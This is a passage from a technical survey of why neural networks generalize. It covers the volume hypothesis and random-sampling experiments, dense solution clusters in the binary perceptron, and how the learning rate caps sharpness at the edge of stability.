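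Guess and Check would take too long to fit 10,000 images, so the posterior was estimated with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width. A million functions drawn from this posterior were compared with those found by SGD. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Under either method, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and the probabilities that the two methods gave such a function typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

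The match is impressive, but the 913 functions are not independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 numbers, one per image. If the same few images are hard for both SGD and the posterior, the two will also give most of the functions similar probabilities.

The posterior in this experiment also differs from the one that Guess and Check samples when it accepts any network with the right labels. For squared error, Mingard and colleagues conditioned the Gaussian process on outputs near +1 or −1. Conditioning only on the signs would also allow functions that barely classify the training images correctly, and these may generalize worse. For cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss, they did condition on the signs, but they had to approximate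 the probabilities. For the comparison, they calculated these probabilities only for functions that the optimizer had found, so they couldn't detect probable functions that training misses.

Training details changed the results even where the posterior stayed the same. With Adam and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size lowered the error to 2.14%.

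The agreement broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. Average test error was then 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for functions sampled from the posterior. Functions found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the training runs, so most runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues suggest that with clean labels, a few functions have so much more volume than the rest that training tends to reach them despite its biases. In their account, noisy labels make the differences in volume smaller, and the biases of training matter more.

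### Guess and Check on a few images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), after running Guess and Check on real images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, given 2 to 32 training examples. They repeatedly drew all the weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network labeled every training image correctly. The training sets had to be tiny because a classifier that labels images by coin flips would need about 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion draws to fit 32 of them.

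Chiang and colleagues reported that Guess and Check had test accuracy comparable to that of SGD when they compared networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights in each layer to a fixed norm. In slides about the work, they say that SGD would do much better if the losses weren't matched, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have higher losses. The volume hypothesis is a claim about most of the volume, but matching by loss excludes many of the networks that a random sample would normally contain.

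Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets and more classes, using searches without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. The networks they found generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. But these searches don't sample from the posterior, and the researchers acknowledge that the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the original result to the starting weights. With each method, they collected 2,000 LeNets that fit the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for Guess and Check. With a standard initialization, which scales each layer's weights according to its size, SGD reached 96.3%. The change didn't improve Guess and Check's accuracy, because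 rescaling a layer of this network doesn't affect the labels it predicts.

Large starting weights hurt SGD because they produce large outputs, which leave almost no gradient once the network classifies the training images correctly. Training then nearly stops, even if the decision boundary is still close to some of those images. The same thing happens in logistic regression after one oversized step.

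Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks that Guess and Check had found, with weights drawn at the standard scale. These networks made no training errors, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks SGD normally finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, at least with so few training examples.

Peleg and Hein also dispute the claim by Chiang and colleagues that Guess and Check improves as networks get wider. Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths at the same normalized loss, which they computed after dividing the output by the Euclidean norm of each layer's weights. This norm overestimates how much a layer can stretch its input, and the error grows with width. A k×k matrix of independent standard normal weights has a Euclidean norm of about k, but it stretches vectors by a factor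 of at most about 2√k. The norm is therefore about 5 times too large at width 100 and 10 times too large at width 400, so equal normalized losses are not comparable across widths. When Peleg and Hein instead normalized by an estimate of how steeply the network's output can change with its input, the accuracy of Guess and Check at a given loss fell with width.

Averaging accuracy over all the networks that fit the data avoids this problem. For Guess and Check, neither this average nor the fraction of random draws that fit the data changed much with width. SGD's accuracy improved with width on LeNet, fully connected networks and a small ResNet (a network with skip connections). More depth made Guess and Check worse, while SGD got worse or stayed the same. In the theorems and experiments on matrix factorization, however, Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth, so neither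 trend is universal.

### Density estimates with more data

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used larger training sets by estimating volumes indirectly. It treated the weights as the positions of particles and used simulation methods from molecular dynamics to estimate the volume of weight space with each combination of training loss and test performance. Physicists call the logarithm of this volume entropy.

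In many of the models Yang and colleagues studied, the volume at low training loss peaked at a test performance similar to or better than that of well-tuned SGD. They call this the high-entropy advantage. The journal version (2026) reports it on four machine learning tasks and finds it more pronounced in narrower networks. In one example, it disappeared once the networks were wide enough. This is compatible with Peleg and Hein's result that SGD benefits more from width than random sampling does.

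Yang and colleagues may disagree with Peleg and Hein partly because the two studies define a fitting network differently. Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low training loss, while Peleg and Hein accepted any network without training errors. A classifier that barely gets its training images right doesn't have a low loss, so requiring a low loss excludes some of the networks expected to generalize worst.

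*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies the same approach to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. The high-entropy advantage was larger than in the earlier work. The proposed explanation is that gradient-based training lowers the loss too fast and gets trapped in solutions that generalize poorly, much as a liquid turns to glass if it cools too quickly. An optimizer based on the sampling method eliminated grokking and found solutions that generalize despite having large weights. If this is right, training in these cases has an implicit bias toward solutions that generalize worse than randomly sampled ones, and good generalization doesn't require a small norm.

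### Counting binary networks by accuracy

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues because their training sets differed in size. They tested sizes in between, using convolutional networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Volume is then a count of weight settings, and g(A, Q) is the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Their base network has 75,958 weights and a hidden layer of 64 neurons, and it sorts images into ten classes. Randomly guessed labels would all be correct for even 30 such images only once in 10³⁰ tries, so Guess and Check is impractical.

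They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through weight space that counts rare networks by making itself visit them often. If the walk visited each weight setting with a probability proportional to 1/g(A, Q), it would spend equal time at every combination of accuracies, however rare. Since g is unknown, the algorithm estimates it along the way:

1. Set g to 1 for every combination of accuracies, and set an update factor f to e ≈ 2.72.
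2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually three to nine, and measure the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Multiply g at the current combination by f, which discourages the walk from returning, and add one to the count of visits there.
5. Once the visits are spread almost evenly, reset the counts, replace f by √f, and continue until f is very close to 1.

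If one combination contains a million times as many networks as another, the walk visits them equally often only when its estimate of g is a million times larger for the first. Equal visit counts therefore indicate that the estimated ratios are about right, and smaller values of f refine them. Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f had fallen from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷. They ran several walks at once, each confined to its own range of accuracies, and let walks with overlapping ranges exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours. The algorithm uses the test labels only to sort networks, not to train them.

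Among networks with no training errors, the number of networks at each test accuracy drops steeply on either side of a peak, so nearly every random sample has a test accuracy close to the peak. The table shows the test accuracy at the peak, followed by the average test accuracy for gradient descent on the full training set, both in percent. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing. The deeper network adds a convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden neurons.

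| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

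For the base network on MNIST, the gap shrinks from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Between 30 and 300 images, the gap shrinks in all six rows. Between 300 and 600, it shrinks in five, but for the deeper network on MNIST it grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points. Pakman and colleagues also trained with small batches, and the gap then grew in three of the six cases between 300 and 600 images, though by no more than 1.1 points. The accuracy of trained networks often varied by several points between runs, so these increases and some of the decreases may be noise.

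With more training images, the accuracy gap between trained and sampled networks clearly narrows in percentage points, but the ratio of their errors doesn't always shrink. On MNIST with 30 images, the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors when sampled as when trained by gradient descent. With 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. This ratio is higher at 600 images than at 30 for all three networks on MNIST, and lower for all three on Fashion-MNIST. In every row, networks sampled with 600 images are still less accurate than networks trained on 300, and the data don't show that the gap would disappear.

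The gradient descent column doesn't show results for plain gradient descent either. Weights that can only be +1 or −1 can't take small steps, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which updates a real-valued copy of each weight and uses its sign in the network. They computed the updates with Adam. Soudry and colleagues showed in simulations of linear classifiers that Adam doesn't always share the implicit bias of gradient descent. The gap therefore measures the advantage of this training method. Binary weights may also be a special case. In the binary perceptron, for example, some algorithms find clusters of solutions that random sampling would almost never find.

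Wider sampled networks were slightly more accurate than the base network in five of the six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect. Pakman and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular networks and data.

### Why random networks generalize at all

With 100 test images, more than half of all possible labelings have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 8 × 10²⁴ has three or fewer. Yet Mingard and colleagues' posterior samples averaged fewer than two errors. Drawing weights at random must therefore be very different from drawing labels at random.

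Part of the reason is that random networks tend to compute simple functions. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the fraction of test images that have a close neighbor with a different label. Simpler functions had higher posterior probability and made fewer errors. Pakman and colleagues cite further work in which a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. In that work, moving the networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened the preference for simple functions and made generalization worse.

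If the true function is simple enough, one can prove that a random sample generalizes. Pakman and colleagues describe arguments of this kind from 2024 by Buzaglo and colleagues and by Berchenko. A basic version needs only a few lines. Let p be the prior probability of drawing weights that compute exactly the true function. These weights always fit the training data, so the volume of fitting weights is at least p. A function with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The expected volume of bad functions that still fit is therefore no more than e^(−εn), and

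average probability that a posterior sample has error above ε ≤ e^(−εn)/p

This is below 1% once n exceeds (ln(1/p) + 4.6)/ε. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, except through p.

A wide network can have a large p because many of its neurons can be idle. Take a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and one output, where each of its 5,050 weights is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the labels. A random draw computes the same function if three particular neurons match those of the small network, which fixes 303 weights, and the other 47 neurons have output weights of zero. The 4,700 input weights of these idle neurons can take any values. So p is at least 3⁻³⁵⁰, and about 7,800 examples guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 99% probability. If the draw had to match all 5,050 weights, the same formula would require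 about 111,000 examples. Each extra hidden neuron adds 101 weights but raises the requirement by only about 22 examples.

Guess and Check would never finish on this problem in practice, but the bound applies to any method that samples from the same posterior. The bound requires a target that the network can represent exactly and that has a reasonable share of the prior probability. Gradient descent could still need far fewer examples.

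### The volume around one trained network

Another approach starts from a trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the network's local volume, which is the probability that a draw from the initialization distribution lands in a surrounding region where networks behave almost the same as the trained one. One of their examples is Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They count a network as similar if its predictions are within 0.01 nats of the original's in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

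Estimating a volume in so many dimensions is difficult. In a given direction, the weights can move some distance r from their trained values before the network's behavior changes too much. In n dimensions, the ordinary volume of the region is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. When n is 31 million, increasing r by one part in a million multiplies a direction's contribution by e³¹, or about 3 × 10¹³. A few rare directions can therefore account for almost all the volume, and a random sample will probably miss them and underestimate the volume.

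The region around any single posterior sample is tiny, so a tiny local volume is not evidence against the volume hypothesis. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing the total volumes of networks that fit equally well but generalize differently. Testing whether training produces posterior samples is even harder, because it requires knowing how often training ends in each region. Mingard and colleagues could count repeated functions because they used only 100 test images and two labels. Two training runs of a language model would almost never give the same predictions, so one would have to group similar networks before counting.

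## Do learning algorithms find solutions that uniform sampling would almost never produce?

In the binary perceptron, a linear classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1, learning algorithms find solutions that uniform sampling would almost never produce. Nearly all of the model's solutions are isolated, meaning that no other solution differs from them in only a few weights, so uniform sampling almost always returns an isolated one. Efficient algorithms instead find solutions in rare clusters, where solutions lie close together, and these generalize better than typical solutions. However, most of the algorithms studied don't use gradients, and a linear classifier with continuous weights has no isolated solutions.

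### Density and capacity

Volume in a binary perceptron is a count of weight settings, as it is in the binary networks trained on images. A binary perceptron with N weights has 2^N possible settings. The constraint density α is the number of training examples per weight.

If the labels are random, a given setting fits each example with probability ½. The expected number of settings that fit all αN examples is 2^N · 2^(−αN) = 2^((1−α)N), which goes to zero when α exceeds 1. The capacity is the highest density at which a solution usually exists, so it can't be above 1. It is about 0.833, which is below this bound because a few unusual datasets with many solutions raise the average.

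Krauth and Mézard predicted this value in 1989 with methods from statistical physics. Ding and Sun proved that the capacity is at least this high, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) proved that it is no higher. Both proofs depended on unverified numerical conditions. Shmalo (2026) reports verifying them in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*.

### Why nearly all solutions are isolated

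Suppose a teacher, a binary perceptron with N = 10,000 random weights, labels 5,000 Gaussian inputs, so α = 0.5. Flipping the signs of k weights turns the teacher's weight vector by an angle θ, where cos θ = 1 − 2k/N, and changes the labels of a fraction θ/180° of inputs. Flipping one weight turns the vector by 1.15° and changes the labels of about 32 training examples.

| Weights flipped | Examples mislabeled, on average | Settings at this distance | Expected number that fit all examples |
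|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 101 | 3 × 10³³ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 20 | 142 | 4 × 10⁶¹ | 0.07 |
| 100 | 319 | 7 × 10²⁴¹ | 5 × 10⁹⁸ |

The angle grows roughly as √k, so the first few flips increase it the most. The number of ways to choose the flips becomes large enough to offset this only at about 20 flips. The probability that any other solution lies within 19 flips of the teacher is below 1%.

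Since the teacher is distributed like a posterior sample, nearly all solutions must be isolated too. If N grows at a fixed density, the distance to the nearest other solution grows in proportion to N. By this calculation, it is at least about 0.2% of the weights at α = 0.5 and 1.8% at α = 1. Even though these distances are small, a search that flips a few weights at a time can't move between two such solutions without mislabeling examples on the way.

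The proof is much harder with random labels, where there is no teacher. *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014) used non-rigorous methods to conclude that solutions are isolated at any density. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved that nearly all solutions are isolated. With high probability, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of them have no other solution within δN flips, where c and δ are positive constants.

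Earlier proofs, by Perkins and Xu and by Abbe, Li and Sly, covered only the symmetric binary perceptron, which requires the output w·x to lie between −κ√N and κ√N on every example, for some fixed κ. If w is a solution, so is −w, and this symmetry keeps the number of solutions close to its expected value. Results about a solution planted in advance, like the teacher above, then transfer to typical solutions. But in the ordinary perceptron with random labels, the number of solutions is typically far below its expected value. Gong and Li found an argument that doesn't depend on this number.

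### Algorithms that reach dense clusters

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, studied four algorithms that fit random labels quickly in experiments. None of them follows the gradient of a loss:

- **Message passing.** Belief propagation estimates how often each weight is +1 among all the solutions. A reinforced version gradually pushes each weight towards its preferred value until all the weights settle, and it works up to a density of about 0.74. Reinforced max-sum is similar and reaches about 0.75.
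- **Local updates.** SBPI and CP+R give each weight a hidden state with a limited number of levels. They update it using only information available at that weight, and reach a density of about 0.69.

To see whether these algorithms find isolated solutions, Baldassi and colleagues took random walks through neighboring solutions, starting from those the algorithms had found. The walks reached distances proportional to N, which would be impossible from an isolated solution. The number of solutions at such distances also grew exponentially with N.

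An ordinary count of solutions can't detect these clusters because they contain too small a share of the total. Baldassi and colleagues therefore weighted each solution w by

(number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the weights)^y

When y is zero, all solutions count equally. Larger values of y favor solutions with many neighbors. Suppose a million solutions have 2 neighbors each and a hundred others have 1,000 each. The hundred solutions contribute 0.01% of the total at y = 0, 4.8% at y = 1 and 96% at y = 2.

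Baldassi and colleagues calculated the weighted count with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. They used the largest y for which their approximation was consistent. At every ratio of training examples to weights below capacity, they found solutions with exponentially many others nearby. Near the center of a cluster, solutions are almost as dense as they would be with no training examples.

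Not every search finds these clusters. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes and gradually accepts fewer of those that increase training errors, often got stuck even at low densities. A similar search that maximized an estimate of the number of nearby solutions, instead of minimizing training errors, succeeded up to a density of at least 0.65.

*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) lists code for replicated SGD on binary networks, which trains several copies of a network while pulling them together. Because this pull favors dense regions, the method's success is weak evidence about ordinary gradient descent. *On the role of synaptic stochasticity in training low-precision neural networks* (2017) analyzes a perceptron with random binary weights, where training adjusts the probabilities of the weights' values. Rounding each weight to its more likely value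 typically gives a solution in the dense region. Gradient descent can train this model because the probabilities are continuous, but the analysis covers the model's typical solutions, not the path that training takes.

### Generalization from a teacher

Baldassi and colleagues also compared error rates on new inputs when a teacher supplies the labels. Typical solutions, which Guess and Check would find, had the highest error rate. SBPI's solutions had a lower one, which closely matched the prediction for solutions with the largest number of close neighbors. The Bayesian average over all solutions had the lowest. SBPI therefore generalizes better than a posterior sample but worse than the posterior average, as the max-margin classifier does when the weights are continuous.

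Solutions in dense clusters generalize better because they are closer to the teacher than typical solutions are, even though the teacher is itself isolated and lies outside the clusters. The error rate falls further if one chooses the solution with the most neighbors at a larger distance d, up to the distance where nearly all solutions count as neighbors. A solution chosen at that distance is near the middle of the whole solution set, which probably explains its accuracy, as it does for a Bayes point.

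### Proofs about clusters and algorithms

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that wide clusters exist and that an efficient algorithm can reach them. They define a cluster as a set of solutions connected by flipping one weight at a time. In the symmetric perceptron at low enough density, one cluster is wide enough to contain two solutions that differ in every weight, but it contains only an exponentially small fraction of all solutions.

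Their algorithm finds a solution in such a cluster with high probability, in time proportional to N². It sets the weights in blocks, without using gradients. After each block, it identifies the examples whose outputs are farthest from zero, then gives each weight in the next block the sign that would move a weighted majority of those outputs back toward zero. The proof applies only at extremely low densities. For κ = 1, the density limit in the construction is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the capacity is about 1.8.

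Abbe and colleagues proved a similar result for the ordinary perceptron, where the widest cluster contains solutions that differ in nearly all their weights. They expected this cluster to be rare too, and Gong and Li's theorem confirms this by showing that almost no solutions have close neighbors.

The margin helps explain which solutions belong to clusters. If all inputs are +1 or −1, flipping one weight changes every output by exactly 2. An isolated solution must therefore have an output below 2 on at least one example, which is small compared with the typical output size of around 100 when N is 10,000. Any method that keeps every output above 2 avoids isolated solutions, whether or not it uses gradients.

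Abbe and colleagues show that almost all solutions that meet a slightly stricter margin requirement belong to clusters whose width is proportional to N. Guess and Check would therefore also find clustered solutions if it accepted only draws with some extra margin, so the contrast between efficient algorithms and uniform sampling depends partly on what counts as fitting the data.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that no stable algorithm can reliably find an isolated solution. An algorithm is stable if a tiny random change to the training inputs changes its output very little. If a stable algorithm reliably found isolated solutions, then after such a change, the region around its original output would usually contain exactly one solution. But neighboring weight settings tend to fit the same data, so a solution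 in one part of the region makes a solution in another part more likely, which limits how often the region can contain exactly one.

If S is the probability that the region contains an isolated solution, this argument gives S + 2S²/9 ≤ 1, so S is at most about 0.842. If a stable algorithm's probability of finding a solution approaches 1, its probability of finding an isolated one approaches 0. Together with Gong and Li's theorem, this means such algorithms almost always find atypical solutions. Gong and colleagues also cite a proof that no stable algorithm can sample the symmetric perceptron's solutions even approximately uniformly, at any density.

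These theorems cover an earlier majority algorithm by Kim and Roche and methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the inputs. Gong and colleagues expect several other algorithms to be stable, but they don't show this for gradient-based training of binary weights.

### Where the clusters break up

Algorithms reach much higher densities in experiments than any algorithm has been proved to reach. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) gave an efficient algorithm that provably works up to a density of 0.1. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, more than tripled this with an algorithm that chooses the weights one at a time, before seeing the input coordinates that later weights multiply. They also proved that no algorithm with this restriction can succeed reliably above 0.367.

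| Examples per weight | Result for the ordinary perceptron with random labels |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's majority algorithm (proof) |
| 0.1 | Discrepancy algorithm (proof) |
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's online algorithm (proof) |
| 0.69 | SBPI and CP+R (experiments) |
| 0.74–0.75 | Reinforced message passing (experiments) |
| 0.77–0.78 | Dense clusters break up (prediction) |
| 0.833 | Capacity |

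The predicted break-up comes from the weighted count. Up to a density of about 0.77, the number of solutions around a cluster's center rises steadily with distance, but at higher densities it no longer does. Baldassi and colleagues suggest that the dense cores are part of one huge connected structure below this density and separate above it. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) uses a different calculation and reports a limit for efficient algorithms of between 0.775 and 0.776. For the symmetric perceptron with κ = 1, it estimates a limit of 1.59 to 1.60. It says the connection between these calculations and real algorithms is still a mystery.

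Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, counts paths through the solution set of the symmetric perceptron along which each solution is very close to the next. According to this calculation, such paths exist only below a critical density. The calculation also relies on approximations from physics. Barbier proposes that local algorithms can train the model efficiently below that density.

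Abbe and colleagues proved that the symmetric perceptron has clusters of width proportional to N at every density below capacity, so the limit must depend on whether an algorithm can reach the clusters, not just on whether they exist. The best algorithms stop working just below the predicted break-up. This is consistent with the break-up limiting them, but nobody has proved that it does.

### Continuous weights

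*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) finds the same combination of isolated solutions and accessible dense regions when weights can take more than two discrete values. A linear classifier with continuous weights has no isolated solutions. If two weight vectors label every example correctly, so does every point on the line between them, and any solution that isn't exactly on a boundary remains a solution after a small enough change in any direction. The max-margin classifier and a posterior sample therefore lie in the same connected region.

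The solutions of a multilayer network generally don't form such a convex set, even if its weights are continuous. Training could therefore favor some regions because they are easy to reach rather than because they have a large volume. The perceptron results show that this is possible but don't establish that it happens in ordinary networks. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether similar wide clusters matter for neural networks more generally.

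## How does the learning rate limit the sharpness that gradient descent can settle at?

Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle at a minimum whose sharpness is above 2/η, because each step there overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so it measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. In neural networks, sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches this limit, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling. Gradient flow has no such limit, so it can reach a different solution than gradient descent does when both start from the same weights.

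### The threshold on a quadratic

The loss ½ax² has curvature a and gradient ax, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηa)x

With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the multiplier is 0.5 and x shrinks steadily. At a curvature of 15 it is −0.5, so x jumps across the minimum at every step but still gets closer to it. At 25 it is −1.5, and the jumps grow without limit. The multiplier reaches −1 at a curvature of 20, which is 2/η.

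A quadratic in many dimensions splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to make gradient descent diverge. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges in both directions at a learning rate of 0.09, but at 0.11 it diverges in the direction with eigenvalue 20 and still converges in the other. Standard (Polyak) momentum with a coefficient of 0.9 raises the threshold from 2/η to 3.8/η.

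Close to a minimum, any smooth loss is nearly quadratic, so the same threshold determines which minima gradient descent can converge to. (A run that landed exactly on a sharper minimum would stay there, but runs from random starts almost never land on one.) The learning rate can only select among solutions that differ in sharpness. In linear regression, the Hessian is XᵀX everywhere, so all interpolating solutions are equally sharp and the threshold doesn't favor any of them. With the single training input (1, 2), for example, the sharpness is 5, and every learning rate below 0.4 leads to the same endpoint. In logistic regression, the curvature vanishes as the weights grow, so a high constant learning rate doesn't change the limit direction either.

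### Two weights whose minima differ in sharpness

The loss ½(xy − 1)² is the loss for the simplest matrix factorization, in which each factor is a single number. Its minima form the curve xy = 1, where the Hessian has y² and x² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two positions. The determinant there is x²y² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0, in the direction along the curve. The other eigenvalue is the sharpness, which equals the sum of the diagonal, x² + y². The flattest minimum with positive weights, (1, 1), has a sharpness of 2. The minimum at (4, 0.25) has a sharpness of about 16 and is stable only for learning rates below about 0.125.

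Gradient flow never changes x² − y², so from a start near (4, 0.25) it stays near there. For gradient descent, let r = xy − 1 be the current error. Substituting the update into x² − y² gives

new (x² − y²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (x² − y²)

Each step therefore makes the weights more balanced, but only slightly unless η|r| is large. The table shows runs that start from (4, 0.3).

| Learning rate | 2/η | Endpoint | Sharpness at the endpoint | Highest loss during training |
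|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | – | (4.00, 0.25) | 16.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | (4.00, 0.25) | 16.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 13.3 | (3.11, 0.32) | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.19 | 10.5 | (1.12, 0.89) | 2.1 | 12.9 |

At a learning rate of 0.15, the first step multiplies the error by −1.4, and the error keeps growing for nine steps. Meanwhile, the weights move towards flatter minima. Once the nearby minima are flat enough to be stable, the error shrinks to zero.

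Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, proved that gradient descent converges from almost every start to a minimum with x² + y² ≤ 2/η if the learning rate η is at most 1/3 and at most 4/(x² + y² + 4), calculated at the starting weights. For the start (4, 0.3), the guarantee covers learning rates up to 0.199. The theorem also allows x and y to be vectors. In one run with ten-dimensional vectors, the distance between x and y fell from 18.0 to 0.015. All the minima give the same product, so in this model the learning rate affects the final weights but not the prediction.

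### Rising sharpness in neural networks

In that example, training starts near a minimum that is too sharp. Neural networks more often start with low sharpness, which then rises. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them for every step. After a brief initial dip, the sharpness rose as long as it was below 2/η. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

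At η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 2/η = 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature. About 215 steps later, the oscillation had grown large enough to make the loss spike. The weights would have diverged on a quadratic, but here training entered a phase called the edge of stability. The loss kept falling over longer periods despite many short-term rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η.

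To check that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down, researchers lowered the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold of 300.

The threshold can be far below the sharpness that gradient flow would reach. For a VGG network (a standard convolutional design) on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 under a close approximation to gradient flow. To stay below the threshold throughout training, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329 steps, and the threshold was 12.5, about 1/180 of the peak under gradient flow.

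The same pattern appeared in many architectures, including a Transformer trained on text. But the sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so it may never reach the threshold. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss becomes flatter as the network's outputs grow. Researchers still lack a general explanation for progressive sharpening.

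### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

The threshold explains only why the oscillation starts. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, found that the cubic term of the loss stops it. When the weights bounce between the walls of a long valley, at a distance x on either side of its floor, the loss is higher than on the floor by about ½Sx², where S is the sharpness. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so its gradient along the valley, ½x²∇S, pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The push has the same direction on both walls because it depends on x², so it accumulates from step to step while the sideways jumps cancel.

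Take a reference point on the valley floor where the sharpness is exactly 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two more numbers describe the surroundings. The first, α = −∇L·∇S, is the rate at which following the loss gradient raises the sharpness, and the second, β = ‖∇S‖², is the strength of the push back. Each step is then approximately

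x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

These equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
2. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows by a factor of 1 + ηy.
3. When |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the cubic term outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness falls.
4. Once y is negative, x shrinks, and the sharpness eventually starts to rise again.

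In continuous time, the equations are a version of the predator–prey model, with the oscillation as the predator and the excess sharpness as the prey. Their steady state is |x| = √(2α/β) and y = 0. With α = β = 1, the steady oscillation has size 1.4. If |x| is 0.1 when the sharpness crosses the threshold, it later peaks at about 3.8. If |x| is 0.01, the peak is about 5.0, because the sharpness has longer to build up before the oscillation stops it.

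Training still makes progress in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues therefore compare gradient descent with a constrained path, along which the loss falls steadily. Each step on this path is an ordinary gradient step followed by a move to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along the top eigenvector. They prove that gradient descent stays close to the constrained path plus the predicted oscillation for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). The oscillation raises the loss by about x²/η.

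The proof assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one eigenvalue near the threshold. It also assumes that the third derivatives of the loss change slowly enough and that curvature in the other directions has little effect. Damian and colleagues tested the predictions on a fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a small Transformer trained to classify sentence sentiment. With squared error, the equations closely predicted the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path, while gradient flow moved steadily away from the actual training run. The oscillation settled at its steady state after a few cycles. Some other experiments, especially with logistic loss, violated the condition on the third derivatives and required a more general version of the equations.

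### Ending well below the threshold

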